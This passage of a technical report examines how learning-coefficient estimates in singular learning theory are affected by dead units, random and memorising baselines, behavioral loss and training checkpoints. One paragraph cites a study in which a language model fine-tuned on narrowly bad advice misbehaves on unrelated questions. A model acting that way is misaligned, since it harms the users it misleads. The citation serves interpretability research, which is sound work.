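Tanh units are never dead in the ReLU sense, but a network can still have more of them than its target needs. Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* bounds λ at solutions where all the weights of the surplus units are zero. The proof covers smooth (real-analytic) activations, so it doesn't apply to ReLUs.

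Kurumadani describes the bound as a count of coefficients of the powers of the inputs in the network's output. The powers of the counted coefficients can add up to at most the number of incoming weights on the surplus units, and the count can't exceed the number of outgoing weights. λ for the surplus units is at most half the count.

With 10 inputs, 5 outputs and no biases, there are 50 first-power coefficients and 1,100 third-power ones. Tanh's Taylor series has no even powers. Each first-power coefficient counts as 1 toward a limit, and each third-power coefficient counts as 3. For 100 surplus units the limit is 1,000, which covers all 50 first-power coefficients and about 317 of the third-power ones. The bound is half the number of coefficients covered, or about 183.

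| Surplus units | Upper bound on their λ | Per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 183 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 1,240 | 1.24 |

A single surplus unit adds at most 2.5 to the local learning coefficient, the same as a ReLU unit with zero outgoing weights. When there are many surplus units, each adds less because they share the same few low-order coefficients.

*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* quotes an exact formula from earlier work for the λ of a tanh network with one input, one output and a target of zero. The formula gives λ = 1/2 for one unit, 5 for a hundred, and 5.65 for the 128-unit network from Vaintrob's example, so the upper bound calculated earlier was exact. The same paper considers 10,000 tanh units with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, also with a target of zero. If the incoming weights are frozen at random values,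 λ is 500,000, or 50 per unit, which is half the number of outgoing weights each unit has. If all the weights can vary, λ is at most about 13,737. How much a surplus unit adds to λ therefore depends heavily on the values of its incoming weights, and the λ of the smaller network cannot be found by subtracting a fixed amount for each deleted unit.

### An unused column

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest published learning coefficients for a network with an unused part. The model compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct them. Each input has one nonzero entry, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model has 18 parameters: 12 weights, in six columns of two, and six biases. Rotating the two-dimensional middle layer doesn't change the output, which leaves D = 17 effective dimensions,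 so D/2 = 8.5.

| Solution | Sixth column | Sixth bias | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | in use | in use | 8.5 | 0.0482 |
| Pentagon | zero | negative | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with positive bias | zero | 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |

In both pentagon solutions the sixth column is zero. If the bias is negative, the sixth output never fires and its three weights add nothing to λ. If the bias is 1/12, the output always fires and equals the average value of the sixth number, and its three weights add 1.5 to λ. So the column's weights alone don't determine whether deleting it would change λ.

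Mean ablation would make the sixth output of the positive-bias solution look unused, as it does with the attention heads that add a constant vector. But replacing that output with zero raises the loss by 1/144, to the same value as the ordinary pentagon's.

### Ablate, then estimate

1. Run the network on a large sample from the data distribution that the estimate will use, and record the largest input each ReLU receives. Its distance below zero is the unit's margin.
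2. List the units that never fire. List the units with zero outgoing weights and the pairs with proportional incoming weights separately.
3. Set the outputs of all the never-firing units to zero together, and check on a fresh sample that the loss is the same up to rounding.
4. Delete those units and estimate λ again with the same nβ, γ, step size and run length.
5. Compare the change in λ̂ with the spread between sampling runs.
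6. Recount the weights and symmetries. Each deleted ReLU unit of the size above removes 16 weights and one rescaling.

Whitaker and Whitley advise against identifying dead units by their gradients, because a working unit can also have a zero gradient when the error is low. They judged units on a validation set and warn that a unit silent there may still fire on the larger training set. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, because a single batch tends to make rare features look dead. If a unit is silent on N independent inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fires on less than about 3/N of inputs from the same distribution. A unit that is silent on ordinary text might fire on code, so a data-refined estimate needs its own search for dead units.

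Deleting a unit that never fires leaves λ unchanged, so any real change in λ̂ at step 4 means that either the sampler is in error or the unit was not dead. Zero-output units need a separate run, in which a fall in λ̂ of up to 2.5 per unit is correct. Duplicates are best left in place, or merged and reported as a different network.

### Nearly dead units and units that wake up

A unit that fires on one input in a billion has the same λ as one that fires all the time, but the sampler can't detect it. Suppose that all 15 non-flat directions of a working unit have curvature 1 on the inputs where it fires and 0 elsewhere. With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, the curvature formula gives:

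| Inputs on which the unit fires | Contribution to λ | Contribution to λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7.5 | 7.43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.5 | 0.08 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

λ distinguishes sharply between dead and nearly dead units, but λ̂ does not. Deleting a unit that fires on one input in 100,000 would hardly change the estimate, so an unchanged λ̂ does not prove that a unit was dead. The ablation in step 3 might also fail to show that such a unit is active, unless the fresh sample contains inputs on which it fires.

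The opposite problem is that the sampler can reactivate a dead unit. Each of the unit's weights drifts by about 1/√γ. If its ten inputs are all around 1, the total input to the ReLU shifts by about 3.3 when γ = 1 and by about 0.33 when γ = 100. A unit with a margin of 1 will regularly reactivate when γ = 1. Its gradient is zero until it fires, so the gradient doesn't steer the sampler away beforehand.

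With accurate sampling this should add little. If the loss is flat until the unit becomes active at a distance of 1 and then rises with curvature 1, that direction adds only about 0.005 to λ̂ at nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, because the steep rise pushes the sampler back. A large step can overshoot the edge of the flat region and add much more. This can be checked by recording whether any of the candidates fire during sampling and repeating the comparison with a stronger pull.

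### What estimates on trained networks show

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of λ̂ before and after deleting dead units. The closest evidence comes from Shirodkar, who trained one-block transformers on modular addition with seven optimisers. With one optimiser, a normalisation step shrank its output to a constant, so the hidden units after it received no information about the input. The weight-refined estimate for those hidden units was 0.4, compared with 17 to 756 for the other six optimisers. The sampler therefore returned nearly zero for a large set of idle weights.

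Shirodkar restricted the sampler to one hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights had both collapsed to zero. The estimate was negative, and no sampler setting made it converge. For the whole network, the estimate was 116.7 with an uncertainty of 2.2. The 2.5 expected from one zero-output unit would barely stand out from that uncertainty, which is a good reason to delete all the candidates of one type together.

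The correction matters much more for some networks than for others. Whitaker and Whitley found that 9% to 19% of the units in small image transformers with ReLUs were dead (995 to 2,001 of 10,752). Shirodkar searched a pretrained and fine-tuned image transformer and found no unit whose incoming and outgoing weights had both collapsed.

### Are dead units part of the solution?

One could object that a network that has switched off its spare units has found a simpler solution, and that deleting those units discards part of the finding. The pentagon with a negative bias supports this objection, since its λ is 1.5 lower than the hexagon's because it ignores one of the six numbers. The Bayesian posterior favors the pentagon when there is little data because of this lower λ.

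The objection holds for the leftover but not for λ. In the 20-unit example, λ is 97.5 with or without the never-firing units, so comparing the network with one that uses all 20 still shows that it is simpler. Removing those units eliminates 37.5 of the 52.5 left over after subtracting symmetries. That 37.5 reflects only that five units are off, which we can report as a count, and gives no information about how the other units compute the answer.

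Dead units are also poor evidence of a simple solution, because many die by accident. Whitaker and Whitley attribute most deaths to large weight updates early in training. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, the number of dead units in their CIFAR-10 transformer fell from 2,787 to 1,511. Reviving dead units by pruning some of their negative incoming weights left only 9, and accuracy rose from 88.75% to 89.29%. The task evidently didn't require those units to be off. However, more units died on the two datasets with ten classes than on the two with 100 or more, as we would expect if easier tasks needed fewer units.

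Shirodkar's experiments suggest that the optimiser matters too. Networks with 64 hidden units learned to copy a network with four, and weight decay switched off spare units under most optimisers. When Shirodkar added noise to the targets, the spare units in networks trained with AdamW fitted the noise instead of dying. Such a network should have a higher λ than one whose spare units are off, and this reflects a real difference in what the two have learned.

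In a second set of Shirodkar's modular addition networks, five trained with one optimiser had 17 to 106 dead units out of 16,384, and estimates between 100 and 151. Two trained with another optimiser had 508 and 721 dead units, and estimates of 77 and 42. These two were simpler by this measure, but at most 4.4% of their units were dead, so most of the difference must come from the units that were still working.

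## Comparing with untrained and memorising networks

Unlike counting symmetries or deleting dead units, comparing with a baseline doesn't require knowing in advance what to look for. The baseline is a network with the same architecture and inputs but without the learned solution, and we estimate its λ in the same way. Its degeneracy can't come from anything the trained network learned, so subtracting it should leave the degeneracy that does.

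The simplest baseline is an untrained network, which still has its initial random weights. The other common choice is a memorising network, trained on answers that follow no rule, so it can only store them.

### Random weights are not a minimum

At a random starting point, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the two-weight chain has loss (ab − 1)² = 0.7225, and the loss slopes downhill towards the curve ab = 1. About half of the weight settings in a small ball around this point have a lower loss than the point itself, so the volume V(t) doesn't shrink to zero with t, and its exponent is 0. The exponent is 0 for any architecture wherever the loss has a slope, so the definition gives no information about the network at such points.

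The estimator does worse. With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, the sampler moves down to the curve, where the average loss is about 0.0005, compared with 0.7225 at the starting weights. The estimate is then about −784, which mostly reflects how much further training could have lowered the loss.

Strengthening the pull by increasing γ doesn't help. When γ is large, the slope lowers the estimate by about (nβ)²|g|²/γ, where g is the gradient, and the curvature raises it by ½ · nβ/γ times the trace of the Hessian. Both terms scale as 1/γ, so their ratio stays the same as γ grows. At (0.5, 0.3) the slope term is about 3,000 times larger than the curvature term, so the estimate stays negative until it is too close to zero to be meaningful.

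### Measuring against the network's own outputs

The remedy that Ji and colleagues used for Pythia-1B, measuring the loss against the network's own outputs, also works for random weights. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already proposed it under the name behavioral loss:

L_B(w) = average over the inputs of |f(x; w) − f(x; w₀)|²

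Here f(x; w) is the network's output on input x when its weights are w. The loss is zero at w₀ and can't be negative, so any choice of w₀, trained or not, is a minimum. For language models, the suggested loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions, instead of squared error.

At (0.5, 0.3), the chain's behavioral loss is (ab − 0.15)². Its minima form the curve ab = 0.15, and λ is 1/2, the same as at a trained solution.

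Bushnaq and colleagues also made the change because different functions can have the same training loss when a network fits its data imperfectly. Suppose a network can only output points on a circle of radius 1, described by one angle, and the correct output is the centre. The training loss is 1 at every angle, so λ = 0. The behavioral loss grows as the square of the change in angle, so λ = 1/2, which correctly counts the angle as a weight that affects the output.

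They infer that λ under the behavioral loss is always at least as large as under the training loss, but this isn't true in general. For example, a squaring unit y = a²x² with target −x² fits best at a = 0. Up to a constant factor, the excess training loss around that point is 2a² + a⁴, so λ = 1/2, while the behavioral loss is a⁴, so λ = 1/4. Their argument compares only the sets of weights that minimize each loss, but λ also depends on how fast the loss rises away from those sets. When a network fits its targets perfectly under squared error, the two losses are the same, so the two values of λ are equal.

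They also drop the limit t → 0 and define a learning coefficient at a chosen loss scale t, as the slope of log V against log t at that point. They call twice this number the effective parameter count. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the coefficient is about 1/4 at scales well above 0.0001, where the fourth power dominates, and 1/2 well below. How to choose the scale is an open problem. For several networks trained from different starting points, they suggest a scale about as large as the variation between them. The estimator's average excess loss is λ̂/(nβ), so if the networks differ by about 0.01 and λ̂ is about 200, nβ would be about 20,000.

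### What theory predicts for random weights

The behavioral loss compares a network with its own original outputs, so a random network has zero loss and the results for perfect solutions apply to it. Graziani notes that the rank in a polynomial network takes its largest possible value on a dense open set of weights. The remaining weights satisfy polynomial equations and have zero volume, so a random draw lands on them with probability zero. If the architecture is also identifiable up to its symmetries at typical weights, this largest rank is D, and the random baseline has λ = D/2. For Graziani's 12-weight network, the baseline is 4 for almost every draw, which matches the value from the symmetry count.

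The baseline therefore gives no information beyond the symmetry count when the list of symmetries is complete. It can still be used to check the sampler, since any gap between λ̂ and D/2 at random weights must be an error in the estimate.

The list can be incomplete because of the data, and in that case the baseline does help. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies networks of K squaring units trained on addition modulo p. The input has two blocks of p entries, each with a single 1 marking one of the two numbers, and the network has p outputs. Each unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, and rescaling makes one direction flat, which leaves 3p − 1 directions. The paper therefore gives λ = ½K(3p − 1) for a typical solution when K is small enough.

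But these inputs create another flat direction. Adding a constant c to a unit's p weights for the first number and subtracting c from its p weights for the second doesn't change the output, because exactly one entry in each block is 1 and the two changes cancel on every input. This leaves at most 3p − 2 non-flat directions per unit. The rank also can't exceed the number of outputs in the whole addition table, which is p² inputs times p outputs.

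With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives λ = 80,896. But the full table has only 148,877 outputs, so λ at random weights is at most about 74,400, and at most about 29,800 on the 40% of the table used for training. Computing the rank at random weights on the actual inputs would account for these limits and for the extra flat direction, even if no one had identified that direction beforehand.

### Random ReLU networks

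ReLU networks need a measured baseline because, with positive probability, they have degeneracy beyond that caused by rescaling. The relevant quantity is the functional dimension, the rank described earlier taken over all possible inputs. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) describes its value on a fixed batch of inputs as the local number of effective trainable parameters for that batch. At almost every random setting of the parameters, λ under the behavioral loss on the batch is half this number.

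*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, whose counts of full-rank random networks appeared earlier, measures it in four steps:

1. Draw weights at random, with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, and biases with a variance of 0.01.
2. Draw inputs from a normal distribution, 100 times as many as the largest possible functional dimension.
3. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at each input.
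4. Stack the gradients into a matrix and find its rank.

The smallest network in those experiments has five input units, three hidden layers of five units and one output without a bias. It has 95 parameters and 15 hidden units, so its functional dimension is at most 80 and λ is at most 40. The measured rank is a lower bound on the functional dimension, so a measured rank of 80 must be exact, but a lower one could in principle result from using too few sample inputs. Repeating the measurement with different numbers of sample inputs did not change the conclusions.

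The paper lists four ways for a random network to fall short of the maximum:

- A unit never fires. In the example this removes 10 from the functional dimension if the unit is in the middle layer, because its 11 weights include one rescaling direction that the maximum already leaves out.
- Two units in neighbouring layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect. This removes 1.
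- A later unit outputs zero over a region where earlier layers had built up detail, which wipes out the effect of the weights behind that detail.
- The outputs of a layer lie in a lower-dimensional plane, so a unit in the next layer can tilt its weights without changing what it computes.

A search for dead units would find only the first mechanism. In the networks that most often reached the maximum, the distribution of functional dimensions had several peaks, spaced one layer width apart. The first mechanism removes a number of dimensions equal to twice the layer width, and the second removes one dimension, so neither explains the spacing, whose cause is unknown.

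The baseline also depends on the shape of the network. The share of random networks at the maximum rose with width when the number of inputs rose too, but fell slightly when the number of inputs stayed at five. Weight settings that compute the same function can also have different functional dimensions. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) gave examples in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) describes this as the general case. It is therefore better to report the spread over many random draws than to use a single draw as the baseline.

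With few examples, the baseline may measure only the size of the dataset. Grillo and Montúfar cite earlier work showing that, in mildly overparametrised networks, most activation patterns have regions where the rank equals the number of data points. In such a region, a network with 1,000 weights and one output has λ = 100 on 200 examples, regardless of its symmetries or dead units.

### Why trained minus untrained is not structure

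Suppose that we have a good baseline and use the behavioral loss for both networks. Their difference still includes more than learned structure, because λ̂ depends on how steep the loss is and training changes the steepness. The curvature formula gives two examples, with nβ = γ = 100:

| What training changes | λ at both points | λ̂ before | λ̂ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
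| A two-way prediction goes from 50% to 99% confident | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

In the first row the weights have grown, which makes the loss steeper. The second row uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a single weight that sets the score. Its curvature is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability, so it falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 as the network becomes confident. Neither change affects λ, but they move λ̂ in opposite directions. Both could happen at once in a real classifier.

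A control inside a single trained network gives a similar result. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asked why a language model fine-tuned on narrowly bad advice starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. One hypothesis was that the weight changes responsible lie along flat directions. Nadaf measured the power with which a behavioral loss rises along the directions of those changes and along a random set of the same size. The powers were 2.001 and 2.002, so neither set was degenerate. The method correctly returned 4.00 on a test case built to rise as the fourth power.

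The two sets differed in total curvature, which was 6.92 times as large for the relevant directions as for the random set. A count of exponents would be the same for both. But if every direction were shallow compared with γ/(nβ), the estimate for the relevant directions would be about seven times as high.

Differences in sampling can also distort the comparison. Both networks need the same nβ and γ, but each needs its own check of the step size. A step size that suits a small random network may be too large for a steep trained one, and the resulting error would look like learned structure. Balancing the weights first removes differences in orbit position, but not the effect of confidence.

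Finally, training creates degeneracy that isn't learned structure. For example, most of Whitaker and Whitley's dead units died by accident during training. Deleting units that never fire from both networks before comparing their shortfalls avoids counting them as learned structure.

### A network that can only memorise

A memorising baseline avoids some of these problems, because it has been trained and sits near a minimum of its own training loss. The best-known example is Panickssery and Vaintrob's 2023 study of modular addition. They trained networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons to add numbers modulo p. As a control, they trained networks of the same architecture on a p-by-p table of random answers, with the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), which a network can only learn by storing it.

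For networks that learned addition, λ̂ was close to 8p, averaged over five runs for each prime. For random operations up to p = 25, it was close to 0.8p², the number of training examples, plus a constant. As theory predicts, λ̂ grew linearly with p for addition and quadratically for memorising. The ranges of p in the two sets of results overlap only between 23 and 25. At p = 25, the formulas give about 200 for addition and at least 500 for the random table.

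The contrast is hard to explain by trivial degeneracy, because both networks have the same architecture and so the same symmetries, and units that never fire add nothing to λ in either. Doubling p doubles the number of weights but quadruples the number of facts to store, and the estimate scaled with the number of facts.

The match in absolute terms is weaker evidence. The theoretical value for addition was 4p for a network with one circuit (a group of weights that does the sum by placing the numbers around a circle), but the measured value was twice as high. Panickssery and Vaintrob suggested this was because the solutions their networks could reach all used at least two circuits. Their convention may add another factor of two, since they use "learning coefficient" for the effective dimension, which is 2λ in this report's notation, whereas the estimator returns λ.

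For the random tables, the close match to the number of examples is also harder to interpret than it seems, because the operation is commutative and many examples come in pairs with the same answer. If the training set was a random 80% of all ordered pairs, a table with p = 25 has about 500 training examples but only about 308 separate facts.

The quadratic fit got worse beyond p = 25. A network has to be large compared with p² to store the table, but the networks grew only in proportion to p, so they did not reach near-zero loss on the larger tables. Panickssery and Vaintrob thought that bigger networks would restore the fit but did not test this.

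λ̂ also hardly depended on the number of circuits. At p = 53, runs learned between four and seven circuits, yet their estimates were within about 10% of each other. The number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues should be either zero or proportional to the number of circuits, depending on whether one circuit is enough for a low loss.

Their explanation is a larger version of the model with loss a²b², where λ is 1/2 on both lines of solutions and at their crossing, even though the Hessian vanishes there. If a few circuits are enough, the solutions that rely on different circuits cross in the same way, and λ at the crossing is the same as for one of them alone. They warned that the result should hold only for a middle range of weight decay, and that in practice a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than this explanation implies.

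This finding is the study's best evidence that λ̂ can reflect structural degeneracy. All the runs had the same symmetries and architecture, and the estimate did not simply track the number of working parts.

A reader of the post asked how many of the flat directions came from dead neurons, or "mostly dead" ones that fire on a tiny fraction of the training set, and how many changed from one training example to another. These cases look the same in λ̂, because a dead neuron and a direction that cancels for a subtler reason both contribute zero. The breakdown wouldn't affect the contrast between linear and quadratic growth, but working out how much of the addition networks' shortfall comes from each source would require counting the dead neurons in both groups of networks.

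### What later work changed

The 2023 study is now mostly of historical interest. It was the first to compare λ̂ with theory in networks of this size, but others have since tested the estimator on far larger models. Vaintrob has also moved away from treating agreement between λ̂ and theory as support for the singular limit, as the example of the network that learns zero showed.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives formulas for λ in squaring networks trained on modular addition. It models a memorising network as one whose incoming weights stay at their random values while the output weights fit the data, and gives λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. For a network that has learned the rule, it gives the typical value stated earlier, ½K(3p − 1).

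These formulas don't show that memorising has the higher λ, although the paper describes it that way. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising value is at most 27,136 and the learned rule's value is 80,896. The memorising value is lower only because its calculation holds two-thirds of the weights fixed. That makes it a weight-refined coefficient, and comparing it with a coefficient for the whole network is misleading. The learned rule's value is for typical weights, and the formula would give the same value for an untrained network. The paper allows that a trained network may effectively use fewer units, in which case K becomes that smaller number. By these formulas, the learned rule then falls below the memorising bound only if it uses fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 units.

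The measurements also differ from the earlier ones in how λ̂ changes with width. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that λ̂ rose only slightly as network size more than tripled. In the 2026 experiments, the final λ̂ grew in proportion to K, even though networks of every width eventually learned the rule. The paper presents this as evidence that wider networks find different solutions, rather than a small solution plus spare units.

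The steepness of the loss may be another reason. With 40% of the table used for training at p = 53, the training loss has at most about 59,600 directions with any curvature, and a network with typical weights reaches that number at about 380 units. Beyond that width, growth in λ̂ would have to come from directions becoming steeper. The sampler's settings make this explanation more likely. With a step size of 0.0001, nβ = 30, γ = 5 and 100 steps of burn-in, directions with curvature below about 3 would still have been spreading when sampling began, if each draw took one step. The paper interprets its absolute values only up to an unknown scale, and keeps the settings fixed so that it can compare networks.

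## Following changes across training checkpoints

The closest match for a trained network is the same network earlier in its training. Both checkpoints have the same architecture, number of weights and data, and we can use the same sampler settings for both. Subtracting one estimate from the other should remove whatever these shared features contribute.

Write λ̂(s) for the estimate after s training steps, and suppose the sampler is always wrong by the same amount b, so that λ̂(s) = λ(s) + b. Then

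λ̂(s₂) − λ̂(s₁) = λ(s₂) − λ(s₁)

If the sampler returns a fixed fraction of λ, every change is scaled by that fraction, but the curve still peaks and levels off at the same steps. The shortfall d/2 − λ is just as easy to compare across checkpoints, because d is constant during training, so a rise of 3 in λ is a fall of 3 in the shortfall. The comparison doesn't require listing the symmetries first, because a symmetry left off the list usually adds the same amount to the shortfall at both checkpoints.

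The exception is a symmetry whose orbit changes size. In the earlier attention head example, λ rises from 19.5 to 22 when the head goes from using two of its four columns to using three. The shortfall falls by 2.5, but the part due to the orbit grows from 6 to 7.5, so the rest of the shortfall falls by 4. The change in λ needs no correction, but the contribution of each source to the shortfall has to be recounted at each checkpoint.

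### What does not cancel

Some errors change as the network trains, so subtraction leaves them in.

**Weight growth.** Larger weights usually raise λ̂ and growing confidence lowers it, as in the comparison with untrained networks, and together they can produce a peak. Suppose the two-weight chain computes a score z = ab, with a = b, and the network gives the right answer probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If we measure the loss against the network's own predictions, the curvature across the orbit is 2z · q(1 − q). With nβ = γ, the curvature formula gives:

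| Score z | Probability q | Curvature | λ | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 1/2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 1/2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 1/2 | 0.03 |

With a thousand such chains, λ̂ would rise from 24 to 155 and fall back to 31, even though the only change was that the network became more confident. Raising nβ/γ from 1 to 1,000 removes the peak, since all five estimates then lie between 0.49 and 0.50. Repeating the estimate at a few checkpoints with a higher nβ/γ is therefore a good test of whether a peak comes from steepness.

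**Dying units.** When a ReLU unit stops firing, λ falls by whatever the unit added. The fall is real, but it may have nothing to do with how the remaining units compute the answer.

Sampling with a fixed step size becomes less accurate as the curvature of the loss increases. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and a step size of 0.0005, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.53 to λ̂. If the curvature grows to 5 during training, the same direction contributes 1.35, although its contribution to λ is still 1/2.

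At a checkpoint that is not a minimum, the slope of the loss lowers the estimate λ̂, as it does at random weights. The error grows with the square of the gradient, so it is largest when the loss is falling fastest, which is often when the network is learning something new. A dip in λ̂ during a steep fall in the loss is therefore weak evidence of a simpler solution.

### The procedure

The usual method comes from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. With checks for the errors above, it has these steps:

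1. Tune the sampler on the final checkpoint, test the settings on several earlier ones, and then keep them fixed.
2. Reuse the same batches and the same random noise at every checkpoint.
3. Save checkpoints densely enough that each suspected change spans several of them.
4. Smooth the curve of λ̂ and find its peaks and plateaus with a rule chosen in advance.
5. Measure the network's behaviour and internal structure separately, without using λ̂.
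6. Record the weight norm (the overall size of the weights), the number of dead units and the Hessian trace at the same checkpoints.
7. Repeat the whole run from several random starting points.

Testing early checkpoints matters because settings that work at the end of training can make the sampler diverge earlier. Reusing the noise in step 2 gives neighbouring checkpoints similar sampling error, most of which cancels when their estimates are compared. Hoogland and colleagues found that this smoothed their curves without changing the overall shape.

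For step 4, they fit a smooth curve to the estimates and take its slope against the logarithm of training time. A plateau is a point where the slope is zero, or where its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a small tolerance. The boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the use of logarithmic time.

Using logarithmic time doesn't change where the slope of λ̂ is exactly zero, because the slope in log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the training step s. It can change which nearly flat stretches count as plateaus. If λ̂ rises by 1 every 10,000 steps, its slope in log time is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 100,000, so the first could fall within a plateau tolerance that the second exceeds.

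The compute required limits how closely spaced the checkpoints can be. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU-hours to compute λ̂ throughout one training run of a model with 3 million weights.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ̂ across training checkpoints in two transformers. The first was a two-layer attention-only language model, trained on part of the Pile. The second had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression, where each input used a new random linear rule that the network had to infer from the earlier examples in that input. The plateaus in λ̂ divided each run into five stages.

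| Model | Training steps | Change found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | predicts each token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | uses position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form, and predictions improve later in the text |
| Language | after 17,000 | none |
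| Regression | 0–1,000 | predicts the same value whatever the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | gets worse still, and more weights collapse to zero |
| Regression | after 320,000 | none |

The measurements behind the last column don't use λ̂. For example, the language model's predictions came closest to the best possible guess from the current token alone at about step 900, where λ̂ has its first plateau. Hoogland and colleagues also zeroed the part of the network that encodes position, which barely affected predictions before step 900 but made them worse afterwards.

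The first four language stages appeared in all five runs from different starting points, and the regression stages were almost identical across five runs. In three of the five language runs, the last stage split in two, but λ̂ was too noisy late in training to draw conclusions from this. The regression model's first two stage boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss, but the language model's are not, so for the language model λ̂ gave information that the loss curve did not.

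This is good evidence that λ̂ changes when the network does, but weaker evidence that λ itself changes. Hoogland and colleagues used nβ of about 22 and γ of at least 100 for the language model. By the curvature formula, a direction then contributes at least half its full value only if its curvature is at least 4.6, so λ̂ depends heavily on how sharply the loss curves.

The falls in λ̂ are the hardest changes to interpret. During the third and fourth regression stages, many of the output weights and many weights in the final layer normalisation (a step that rescales the network's internal signals) went to zero. The network's prediction then depended on only a handful of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because many of the weights no longer affect the output.

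Even that part need not be a fall in λ. Suppose a normalisation weight a and an output weight b multiply together as in the chain. While the network uses them at (a, b) = (1, 1), λ is 1/2. If both go to zero and the correct contribution becomes zero, the loss is a²b², and λ is still 1/2. But this loss is almost flat near the origin, so with nβ = γ = 67, roughly the values for the regression model, λ̂ falls from 0.40 to about 0.01.

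The language model's λ̂ also fell while the previous-token heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that interaction between heads may be involved. The free energy formula allows λ to fall at constant loss, but nobody has a full account of when this should happen during training.

In the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while λ̂ was still rising, and from about step 120,000 the curvature rose while λ̂ was falling. So λ̂ was not just a rescaled Hessian trace in this model.

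A difference between λ̂ and the Hessian trace isn't by itself a sign of degeneracy, because each direction's contribution is capped in λ̂ but not in the trace. Suppose nβ = γ and a network has ten directions with curvature 1 and one with curvature 100. If the ten flatten to 0.1 while the other steepens to 200, the trace rises from 110 to 201 and λ̂ falls from 3.0 to 0.95. All eleven directions are still quadratic, so λ stays at 5.5.

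### Grokking

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and generalising. It is a useful test of λ̂ because the network changes a great deal while training accuracy hardly changes, so changes in λ̂ can't just reflect training accuracy. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues tracked λ̂ in the squaring networks described earlier, with 1,024 hidden units, as they trained on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points.

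On average, the networks fitted the training data almost at once but did poorly on the rest of the table for a long time. λ̂ rose to a peak during this delay, then fell as accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply, even though the sampler used only training data. The pattern held for other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay, with larger learning rates giving lower peaks and shorter delays. Cullen and colleagues note that *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* had reported similar results in 2023.

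With 100 runs, the peak is unlikely to be an accident of one starting point. But averaging can hide the order of events within each run, because networks generalise at different times. Aligning the curves on the step at which each network generalises would show whether λ̂ reliably peaks before the network generalises.

Cullen and colleagues also estimated the Hessian trace at each checkpoint. The trace and λ̂ stayed close together until the end of grokking, and both peaked before the networks generalised. Curvature therefore reproduces the part of the λ̂ curve that matches the transition. This is consistent with the loss becoming shallower as the network changed, whether or not λ changed.

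After the networks had generalised, λ̂ kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as weight decay simplifying the network while sharpening the directions it still uses. This may be right, but the eleven-direction example gives the same pattern with constant λ. Re-estimating λ at a few checkpoints with a higher nβ/γ would help decide between the two explanations. Longer sampling runs would also help, since the sampler had probably not finished spreading along the shallow directions at the settings used.

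*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares λ̂ with a feature count on the same task, using a different architecture. The feature count estimates how many separate features a layer represents, using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits the layer's activity into many rarely active parts). It dropped sharply when the network generalised, whereas λ̂ rose early and then declined smoothly over the rest of training.

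The two measures had a correlation of 0.908. But two quantities that both fall over a training run will correlate strongly even if only one of them reflects the transition. Similarly, the model-wide trend produced most of the correlation in Pythia-1B. A better test would be to remove the shared trend and then correlate the changes between checkpoints.

### Three phases of a gridworld agent

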